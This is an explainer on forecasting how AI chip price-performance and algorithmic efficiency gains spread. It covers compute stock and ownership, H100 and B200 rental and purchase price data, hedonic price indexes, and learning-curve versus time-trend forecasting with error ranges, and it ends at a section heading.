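# Forecasting how AI hardware and algorithmic efficiency gains spread through markets

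## What spreads, and what a forecast must predict

Forecasters of AI diffusion estimate how fast better chips and more efficient training methods reach the companies, researchers and governments that could use them. Diffusion means the spread of a technology across buyers, developers or countries after it becomes available. It takes time even when the improvement is large, because factories have to make the new chips, data center operators have to find power for them, and owners of older chips may prefer to wear them out before replacing them. Forecasters predict the pace with tools from several fields, including price indexes, learning curves from manufacturing and market prices from finance.

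### Chips, compute and algorithms

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Training and inference both require calculation, called compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

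Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that accelerators are roughly 10 to 1,000 times as fast and energy-efficient as ordinary processors on AI work. The first stage of training a leading model, which takes the most computation, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Buyers compare accelerators by price-performance, the calculations per second per dollar of purchase price.

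Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of model performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs or training methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens the effect to growth in the hardware fleet. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer with 1,000 chips can do what previously took 2,000. New chips have to be manufactured and bought, whereas any developer who learns of a new method can try it on the machines they already have.

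### Four quantities that come apart

A forecast of "progress in AI hardware" could predict the best technology on sale, its price, the number of units sold or installed, or the share of potential users who have it. These can change at very different speeds.

In an invented market of 1,000 firms, 100 firms own a total of 2,000 accelerator chips. Each chip has a speed of 100 and sells for $10,000. Then a chip with a speed of 200 comes out at $16,000. Over the next year, the existing owners buy 480 of the new chips, five newcomers buy 20 in total, and nobody scraps an old one.

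| Quantity | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the best chip | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Price per unit of speed, best chip | $100 | $80 | −20% |
| Installed base, in chips | 2,000 | 2,500 | +25% |
| Share of firms with any chip | 10% | 10.5% | +0.5 points |

The best technology has doubled in speed, but the share of users has hardly changed. Even the installed base (all the accelerators in use at a given time) has two growth rates here, 50% for total speed and 25% for the number of chips.

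The real market has the same gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures accelerators in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The difference comes from assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. The mix of chips being sold also changes faster than the mix in the total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one new model, the B300, already made up most of the compute capacity that Nvidia was selling.

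The stock of AI compute can grow without spreading to more owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The companies that use the hardware may also not be the ones that own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies.

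The share of American businesses using AI has grown much more slowly than global AI compute. The share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to US Census Bureau survey data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Global AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate summarized in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). At that pace, it would have roughly tripled over the same eleven months.

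The reported share of firms using AI also depends heavily on which firms are counted and how they are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), uses payment records, which cover a different set of firms, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Results also depend on the survey's wording. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI use "in producing goods or services" but has asked about any business function since November 2025, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison charts both versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*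 (2026) and marks them as not comparable. If a forecaster joined the two series, the change in wording would look like a surge in adoption.

### How efficiency spreads capabilities

The word "diffusion" itself has two meanings in this field. A glossary for the US Congress, USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), uses "AI diffusion" for the large-scale adoption of AI in organizations, which is roughly what the Census surveys track. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study something else: the spread of the ability to train a model of a given quality. Their model links that ability to money in two steps:

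p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is a developer's spending on training compute. The function f_h, hardware price-performance, converts dollars into operations. The function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, converts operations into performance p, a direct measurement such as accuracy on a test set. Both functions improve over time, so the same spending yields more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call the combined relation compute investment efficiency.

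Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, for rich and poor developers alike.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the outcome with three actors and an unspecified "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that performance rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in spending or in combined efficiency, and that Capability X requires 90 points. A tenfold efficiency gain could come from chips that give twice the operations per dollar and algorithms that need a fifth of the compute.

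| Combined efficiency | Lab spending $100 million | Company spending $1 million | Individual spending $10,000 | Cost of Capability X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 40 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 50 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 110 | 90 | 70 | $1 million |
| 100,000 | 130 | 110 | 90 | $10,000 |

The last column shows the access effect, and each actor's own column shows the performance effect. The lab reaches Capability X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the lab is 40 points further on, presumably with capabilities nobody else can reproduce. So a capability can spread to everyone while the leader keeps its advantage.

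Pilz and colleagues took this pair of effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on what would happen if AI systems learned from less data. Let f(d) be the performance a developer gets from a quantity of data d, and suppose more data always helps. A gain in data efficiency then works as if the developer had a larger quantity g(d). Performance rises to f(g(d)), and the developer can match the old performance with less data. Tucker and colleagues examined the intuition that such gains would expose data-rich companies to new competitors and found it only partly correct. One reason, which this model leaves out, is that an improvement that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand.

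### When leaders lose their lead, or extend it

The steady 20-point gaps in the table come from the assumption that performance rises with the logarithm of spending, without limit. But performance on many tasks has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further progress is worth little. If the invented scale stopped at 100 points, the company would match the lab once efficiency had risen 10,000-fold, and the individual would match it after another hundredfold gain.

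However, a system can keep becoming more useful as its test score nears the maximum. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system whose success rate rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. The expected number of tasks completed before the first failure is p/(1 − p), where p is now the success rate, so it rises from 99 to 999.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget, who benefits only from shared progress in chips and algorithms, with a leader who also raises spending exponentially. It proves that if the performance measure has an upper bound, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. The same trend may underlie both a bounded measure, such as a coding agent's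 success rate on one-hour tasks, and an unbounded one, such as the length of the longest task it can manage. Whether followers catch up therefore depends partly on what the user values; a cheap phone, for example, has long been enough to beat a human at chess.

The theorem concerns the long run, and the short run can look different. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), the leader's advantage in prediction error widens before it narrows. The advantage peaks about three years after the small budget was state of the art under the paper's main assumptions, or about ten years after under an older estimate of how error falls with compute.

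Pilz and colleagues discuss three complications that their basic model leaves out, including rising budgets. Companies' investment in AI grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, and this extends their lead.

Developers also have unequal access to the improvements themselves. Leading developers have become secretive about their methods, and some design their own chips, so in effect each developer has its own f_a. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated these differences from 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same benchmark score, although this estimate also includes the effects of better data and help from stronger "teacher" models. At the frontier, the amount of training compute accounted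 for 80–90% of performance. Secret methods therefore seem to matter less for who leads than for who can build a good small model with little compute, and most diffusion happens through such models.

Followers can often avoid the leader's training costs. They can pay to query the leader's model, use an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), or steal a model's parameters. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. A forecast based on training costs alone will therefore tend to predict that small actors gain a capability later than they actually do.

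### Single numbers and ranges

A point forecast gives one value, while a distribution gives the possible values and their probabilities. Forecasters often summarize a distribution as a median and a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Epoch AI reports its estimates of present-day compute this way. For the end of 2025, its median for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its median for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI, despite its lower median. Intervals also make a forecaster's confidence testable, because if the true values fall outside them far more than one time in ten, the intervals were too narrow.

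Different users care about different parts of the distribution. A chip buyer weighs buying today against the better chip the same money may buy next year. A lender who accepts accelerators as collateral worries mainly about the bad case, in which new chips arrive quickly and old ones lose their resale value before the borrower repays.

Governments want to know how long only a few actors will have a dangerous capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period for preparing defenses, which starts when a leading developer discovers the capability and ends when it spreads to malicious or careless actors. Some proposals would monitor training runs above a compute threshold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that algorithmic progress would force regulators to keep lowering the threshold. The paper cites estimates of that progress ranging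 from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 times more compute than a small group can afford. If chips got no cheaper, the group could train it after 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one. The geometric mean of the two rates, about 13-fold a year, gives 2.7 years. A government that prepared its defenses by then would be a year late if the fast estimate were right.

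## How the price of AI computing is measured and how fast it falls

Those waiting times assumed that chips get no cheaper. But almost every new generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar, so the small group could afford its dangerous model sooner. How much sooner depends on which price the forecaster projects. Analysts use four prices, and one can fall while another holds steady or rises.

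### Four prices for one chip

The simplest measure is the release price per FLOP/s, which is a chip's launch price divided by the top speed on its specification sheet. Price-performance is the inverse of this ratio, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it in inflation-adjusted dollars. Researchers can calculate either ratio for chips going back to the 2000s, but speed is the only chip feature that both include. A quality-adjusted price index also accounts for memory and other features to estimate how the price of a chip of constant quality changes over time.

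Total cost of ownership is what the owner pays over the chip's life, including the server around it, the network, the building and the electricity. Analysts usually state it per hour. In an invented example, an accelerator and its share of the server and network cost $50,000, and it draws 1.5 kilowatts with cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 12 cents an hour. The purchase adds $1.14 an hour if spread over five years, or $1.90 if the chip becomes obsolete after three. The assumed useful life therefore affects the total much more than the price of electricity does.

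The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes real estimates of this kind. Its *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a large cloud company in July 2026. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's generation, Hopper. A later Blackwell chip, the GB300, costs $2.31 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers about a third more peak performance per purchase dollar than the earlier Blackwell chips. But peak performance is a poor guide to cost on some workloads. In one comparison in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $0.88 to produce on the GB300 and $0.80 on the older B200.

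The hourly rental price is what a cloud company charges a customer to use a chip. It matters most to developers that own little hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can change a lot within a month.

### Adjusting a price for quality

Economists build quality-adjusted indexes with hedonic regression, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what buyers pay for each one. A researcher collects the prices of many chips over two or more years and fits an equation such as

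ln P = a + b₁ ln S + b₂ ln M + dT

where P is a chip's price, S its speed and M its memory. T is 0 for chips on sale in the first year and 1 for chips on sale in the second. The coefficient b₁ is the percentage by which the price rises when speed alone rises by 1%, and b₂ does the same job for memory. The coefficient d picks up the change in price that differences in quality cannot explain.

Take the two invented chips from the market of 1,000 firms, the old one with a speed of 100 at $10,000 and the new one with a speed of 200 at $16,000, and give them 80 and 120 gigabytes of memory. Two chips are too few to estimate the coefficients, so suppose that a regression on a larger sample has produced b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.3. At the old year's prices, a chip as good as the new one would have cost

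$10,000 × 2^0.6 × 1.5^0.3 ≈ $17,100

The new chip costs $16,000, which is 60% more than the old one, but its price per unit of speed is 20% lower and its quality-adjusted price is 6.5% lower.

Dividing price by speed amounts to a hedonic regression with b₁ fixed at 1 and b₂ at 0, which assumes that doubling a chip's speed doubles its value and that memory adds nothing. The measured price change depends on these values. If buyers cared more about memory, so that b₁ were 0.3 and b₂ were 0.6, the new chip's quality-adjusted price would be 2% higher than the old one's.

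The method is hard to apply to AI chips for two reasons. First, fast chips usually also have a lot of memory, so it is hard to estimate from a regression how much buyers are paying for speed and how much for memory. Second, prices include the seller's profit. If a dominant seller raises its margin, a hedonic index counts the increase as inflation, even if the chips have become cheaper to make.

### Two decades of Nvidia data center chips

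The most detailed recent study fits a separate trend to each characteristic instead of combining them in a hedonic index. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center GPUs that came out between the mid-2000s and 2025. They fitted each characteristic Y to an exponential curve over time t:

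Y = αe^(βt)

The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. The results for the whole set of chips were:

| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed (FP32) | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |

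FP16 and FP32 are formats that store each number in 16 or 32 binary digits (bits). Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. Nvidia's data center GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speed for the older chips instead. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Part of the 62% growth rate therefore comes from specializing the chips for AI, which a manufacturer can do only a limited number of times.

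Rising prices take back some of the gain. Dividing the growth factor of speed by that of price gives the growth in price-performance:

1.623 / 1.148 ≈ 1.414

This implies that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by about 41.4% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues got 40.8% when they fitted a curve to speed per dollar directly. For 32-bit speed, the division gives 31.9% and the direct estimate is 31.3%. The small differences probably arise because only some of the chips have a known price. At 40.8% a year, speed per dollar doubles every 2.0 years, compared with 1.43 years for speed alone, and the price of a unit of speed falls by 29% a year. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the fall somewhat steeper.

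The release prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually doesn't announce an official price for its best data center chips, and it negotiates bulk deals with large customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered prices from databases and websites, and had to drop about a third of the chips from the per-dollar analysis. When they looked only at the fastest chip of each year, the release price rose faster, by 22.7% a year, and the gain in speed per dollar was two to three percentage points lower.

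Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processing cores, has improved much more slowly. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year. If the paper's trends held for ten years, 16-bit speed per dollar would grow 31-fold and bandwidth per dollar 2.1-fold. In some AI workloads, the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. The true price of computing then falls more slowly than the price per FLOP/s, and a hedonic index that gave proper weight to bandwidth would reflect the slower decline.

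### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has estimated the same trend several times. An early study covered 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, including many made for video games, and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Later studies, in 2023 and 2024, covered about 170 devices. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reported the growth in raw speed. Epoch AI's newest estimate covers 24 accelerator models and weights each one by how much buyers spent on it.

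| Estimate | Chips | Measure of speed | Gain per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023–24 studies | About 170 devices | 16-bit | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data center GPUs, to 2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, newest estimate | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Any format, adjusted for bits | 49% |

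The choice of chips explains some of the gap. In Epoch AI's early study, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew by 40% a year, among the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same rate. But Epoch AI distrusted its figure, because researchers might have moved to better chips as their budgets grew, and the difference from the full set of GPUs was not statistically significant.

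Tensor cores explain more of the difference. Epoch AI's later studies treated ordinary cores and tensor cores as separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to the tensor cores' speed as soon as a chip had them. Suppose ordinary cores go from a speed of 10 to 20, while tensor cores, which arrive partway through, go from 100 to 200. Each series doubles, but the fastest speed available to an AI developer rises twentyfold. The combined series describes what AI developers gained, but it is riskier for forecasting because extrapolating it projects a one-time jump into the future.

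For 32-bit arithmetic, the two estimates of yearly growth differ widely in raw speed (51% and 28%) but hardly at all in speed per dollar (31% and 30%). Nvidia's data center chips improved faster than the broader group, but their prices apparently rose faster too.

Mixing number formats can inflate the trend far more than any of these choices. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, a trend known as Huang's law after Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia compared 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip, and counted a twofold speedup that works only when half the numbers are zero. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the shorter format accounts for a factor of about four and the zeros for another two. The remaining gain of about 130-fold is still very large, but the gains from shorter formats cannot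 continue for long because developers cannot go much below 4 bits.

Epoch AI's newest estimate avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. It then divides the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by the total spending on them. The fitted growth rate of performance per dollar is 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still listed the same rate in November 2026. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%, slightly above the 41% found by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The record covers only twelve quarters, though, and the growth rate calculated from just the first and last quarters is only about 40% a year.

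Because this measure is weighted by spending, it reflects how quickly buyers adopt new chips as well as how quickly the technology improves. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when most of the money went to H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance as in early 2023, but a dollar spent on H100s bought only 25% more. Most of the improvement therefore came from buyers switching to newer models. A forecast that assumes steady growth of 49% a year would miss the slow growth while buyers stay with one model and the fast growth when they switch.

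### What an H100 has cost since 2023

The purchase price of the H100 has fallen steadily, while rental prices have changed much less regularly. Epoch AI estimates that a typical buyer paid $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

During the shortage of 2023 and 2024, server makers widened their profit margins and server prices spiked. By 2025 rental companies had plenty of chips and competed on price. H100 rents then rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the price of a one-year contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

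SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. AI coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models all needed more compute. Meanwhile, contract prices for two common types of computer memory had risen to four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or cancelled new data centers, which kept new chips off the rental market just as customers wanted them. Buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026, so many turned to older chips.

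A new generation normally pushes down the rent of the old one, but here the shortage of new chips pushed it up. The same thing happened again in late summer. The trading platform Ornn recorded an H100 rent of $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The newer B200 rented for $6.75. On paper, a B200 performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the older chip was no cheaper per operation.

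The main indexes hardly moved when the market looked weaker in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described SpaceX cutting the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as customers returned hardware. New US restrictions on remote access from China were also freeing up chips. In early December, the Ukrainian news article *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) quoted Ornn's head of markets calling the effect a one-time dip. Ornn's price for a B200 was $8.92, 40% higher than three months before, and SemiAnalysis's was $6.62, up 20%.

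### Why two H100 prices can both be right

Such disagreements between indexes are common. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals with the median advertised price. The index stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16. The provisional median for October 12–18 was $3.53, or 29% higher.

The lower figure is based on the prices customers paid to neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It gives more weight to larger rentals and limits the influence of extreme prices. The higher figure is the median of 36 rates that 34 providers advertised for renting a chip immediately without a contract, so a provider with a few chips counts about as much as one with thousands.

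Suppose one large provider rents out 900 chips at $2.60 an hour, while three small ones rent out 100 between them at $3.50. The volume-weighted average price is $2.69, but the median of the four advertised rates is $3.50, even if every provider charges what it advertises.

Large customers negotiate discounts, and most rentals run on private contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis notes that providers often leave their advertised on-demand rates unchanged for long periods and adjust them only after contract prices have moved. When demand changes, the share of chips in use usually changes first. An advertised rate can therefore be close to what a new customer would pay today but still be a poor guide to the price of most computing.

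Contract length makes an even larger difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data center deals by yearly revenue per megawatt. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Chip owners accept a lower rate in exchange for years of guaranteed income. Futures contracts settle against a rental index, so a trader has to know which price the index tracks.

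### Does computing always get cheaper?

The claim has held up well for the price per operation of successive chips over a decade. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. But the claim was false for the price of an hour on a given chip during much of 2026.

The claim conflates what a chip costs to make, what the seller charges for it, and what a renter will pay when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price as gross margin, which implies a price of around $32,000. If competition forced the price down to $16,000, Nvidia would still have a gross margin of 60%, and buyers would get twice the performance per dollar without any improvement in the chip.

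Production costs can also rise without changing the selling price if Nvidia accepts a lower margin. High-bandwidth memory makes up about $2,900 of the B200's production cost. If the memory's price doubled, the chip would cost $9,300 to make, or 45% more, but at an unchanged selling price Nvidia's margin would fall only to 71%. The true margin is somewhat lower in both cases because, as Epoch AI points out, the estimate excludes research and development, and Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins.

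Profit margins also distort comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But until recently Google built TPUs for its own data centers, so Epoch AI counts what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Epoch AI priced Nvidia's Blackwell chips at production cost, their performance per dollar would be about five times higher, exceeding the TPU's. The comparison is therefore a much better measure of what each company pays for computing than of how efficient each chip's design is.

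Adding chips and data centers takes months or years, so when demand jumps, rents rise until some customers give up, regardless of what the chips cost to own. In early September 2026, SemiAnalysis put the rent of a B200 at $5.52 an hour, about three times its July estimate of what the chip cost a large cloud company to own. A glut would push rents down, possibly below the full cost of ownership. The owner of the hypothetical $50,000 accelerator pays 12 cents an hour for electricity to run it. If no better offer came, renting it out at 50 cents an hour would still beat leaving it idle, though the owner would never recover the purchase price.

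Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of using AI models fell, partly because of cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Better algorithms can make a capability cheaper even while computing gets more expensive. At the contract price of October 2025, $1 million would rent an H100 for about 588,000 hours. By March 2026 the rental price had risen 38%, and the same money would rent only 426,000 hours. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate cited earlier, the same result would have taken 37% less compute by March and cost about 13% less.

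## Extrapolating costs with learning curves and time trends

Chip rental prices can jump within months, as the H100's did, but anyone planning a data center or a compute threshold needs a rough estimate of costs five or ten years ahead. Forecasters often make one by extending a long-run trend. Under a time trend, the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under a learning curve, also called Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

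Each rule started in a single industry. Theodore Wright described the learning curve in a 1936 study of airplanes. Gordon Moore, later Intel's chief executive, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers then found exponential improvement in many other products, mostly at much slower rates.

### Two rules in logarithms

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a product's unit cost in year t. The time trend is then a straight line:

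y_t = y_0 + μt

The slope μ, called the drift, is negative when the product gets cheaper, and cost falls by 1 − e^μ each year. The learning curve is also a straight line, but it replaces time with x_t, the logarithm of all the units ever made:

y_t = y_0 + ωx_t

Here y_0 is the log cost of the first unit. Each doubling of cumulative production reduces cost by a fraction 1 − 2^ω, called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an ω of about −0.32.

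Now suppose that cumulative production grows at a steady rate, so that x_t = x_0 + rt. Substituting this into the learning curve gives

y_t = (y_0 + ωx_0) + ωrt

which is a time trend with a drift of μ = ωr. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the equation is known as Sahal's identity. As long as r stays constant, no amount of cost data can show which rule is correct.

If a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every year, then r is ln 2, or about 0.69, and cost falls 20% a year. If doubling takes two years, r is half as large and cost falls about 10.6% a year, which compounds to 20% over two years.

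Learning curves and time trends give different forecasts only when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every two years for a decade, with costs falling 20% per doubling, and then starts doubling every year. Five years after that change, the forecast cost is 57% of its level at the time of the change under the time trend and 33% under the learning curve.

### From a trend to a range of prices

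In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and four other rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data available up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. They tested 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. The learning curve did best, with the time trend close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but made large and erratic forecasting errors, so they left it out of the final ranking. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

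A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how wrong a trend can be than from picking the best rule. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the likely error. They modeled the log cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

In a random-walk model, the log cost changes each year by the drift plus a random shock n_t, whose standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. An ordinary regression treats a shock as temporary. If a shortage pushes a price 10% above the trend line, the regression forecast returns to the line, whereas the random-walk forecast starts from the higher price.

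To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift and extends it from today's price. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of K², so τ of them add up to K²τ.
- The estimated drift is itself off. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies the variance by τ².

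The total error variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the forecast horizon and m is the length of the historical record. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the horizon is longer than the record, most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend itself.

Consider an illustrative chip whose price per unit of speed has a drift of −0.30, or a fall of 26% a year. That is slightly slower than the 29% a year implied by the Nvidia data of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Let K be 0.2 and let the forecaster have ten past yearly changes. The central forecast for five years ahead is

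e^(−0.30 × 5) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% of today's price

The error variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/10) = 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.55. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of −1.5, which converts to about 8% to 65% of today's price.

Even this range is too narrow, for two reasons. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same ten changes, which calls for Student's t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails. Shocks also tend to persist from one year to the next, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond represented it by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Bad years then tend to come together instead of canceling out, and the error variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

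A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

With their preferred θ of 0.63, the multiplier of K² in the example rises from 7.5 to about 12.7.

| Treatment of the shocks | 95% range, as a share of today's price |
|---|---|
| Independent, K known | 8% to 65% |
| Independent, K estimated from ten changes | 6% to 77% |
| Carried over (θ = 0.63), K estimated | 4% to 112% |

The central forecast is 22% in every row, but in the last row the forecaster can no longer rule out that the chip will cost more in five years than it does today.

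Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five past yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. But with θ set to zero, it predicted mean squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 fixed this, but that value is partly a fudge factor, because they chose it to match the errors. The average of the values estimated for individual technologies was only about 0.25.

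The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out nuclear power. Even the remaining technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

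The fastest-improving technologies were also the most volatile. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, while DRAM, the main working memory in computers, had a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line through all the technologies, which gives a K of about 0.25 for a drift of −0.30, so the illustrative chip is a little less volatile than a typical technology improving at its pace.

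### Why learning curves rarely win

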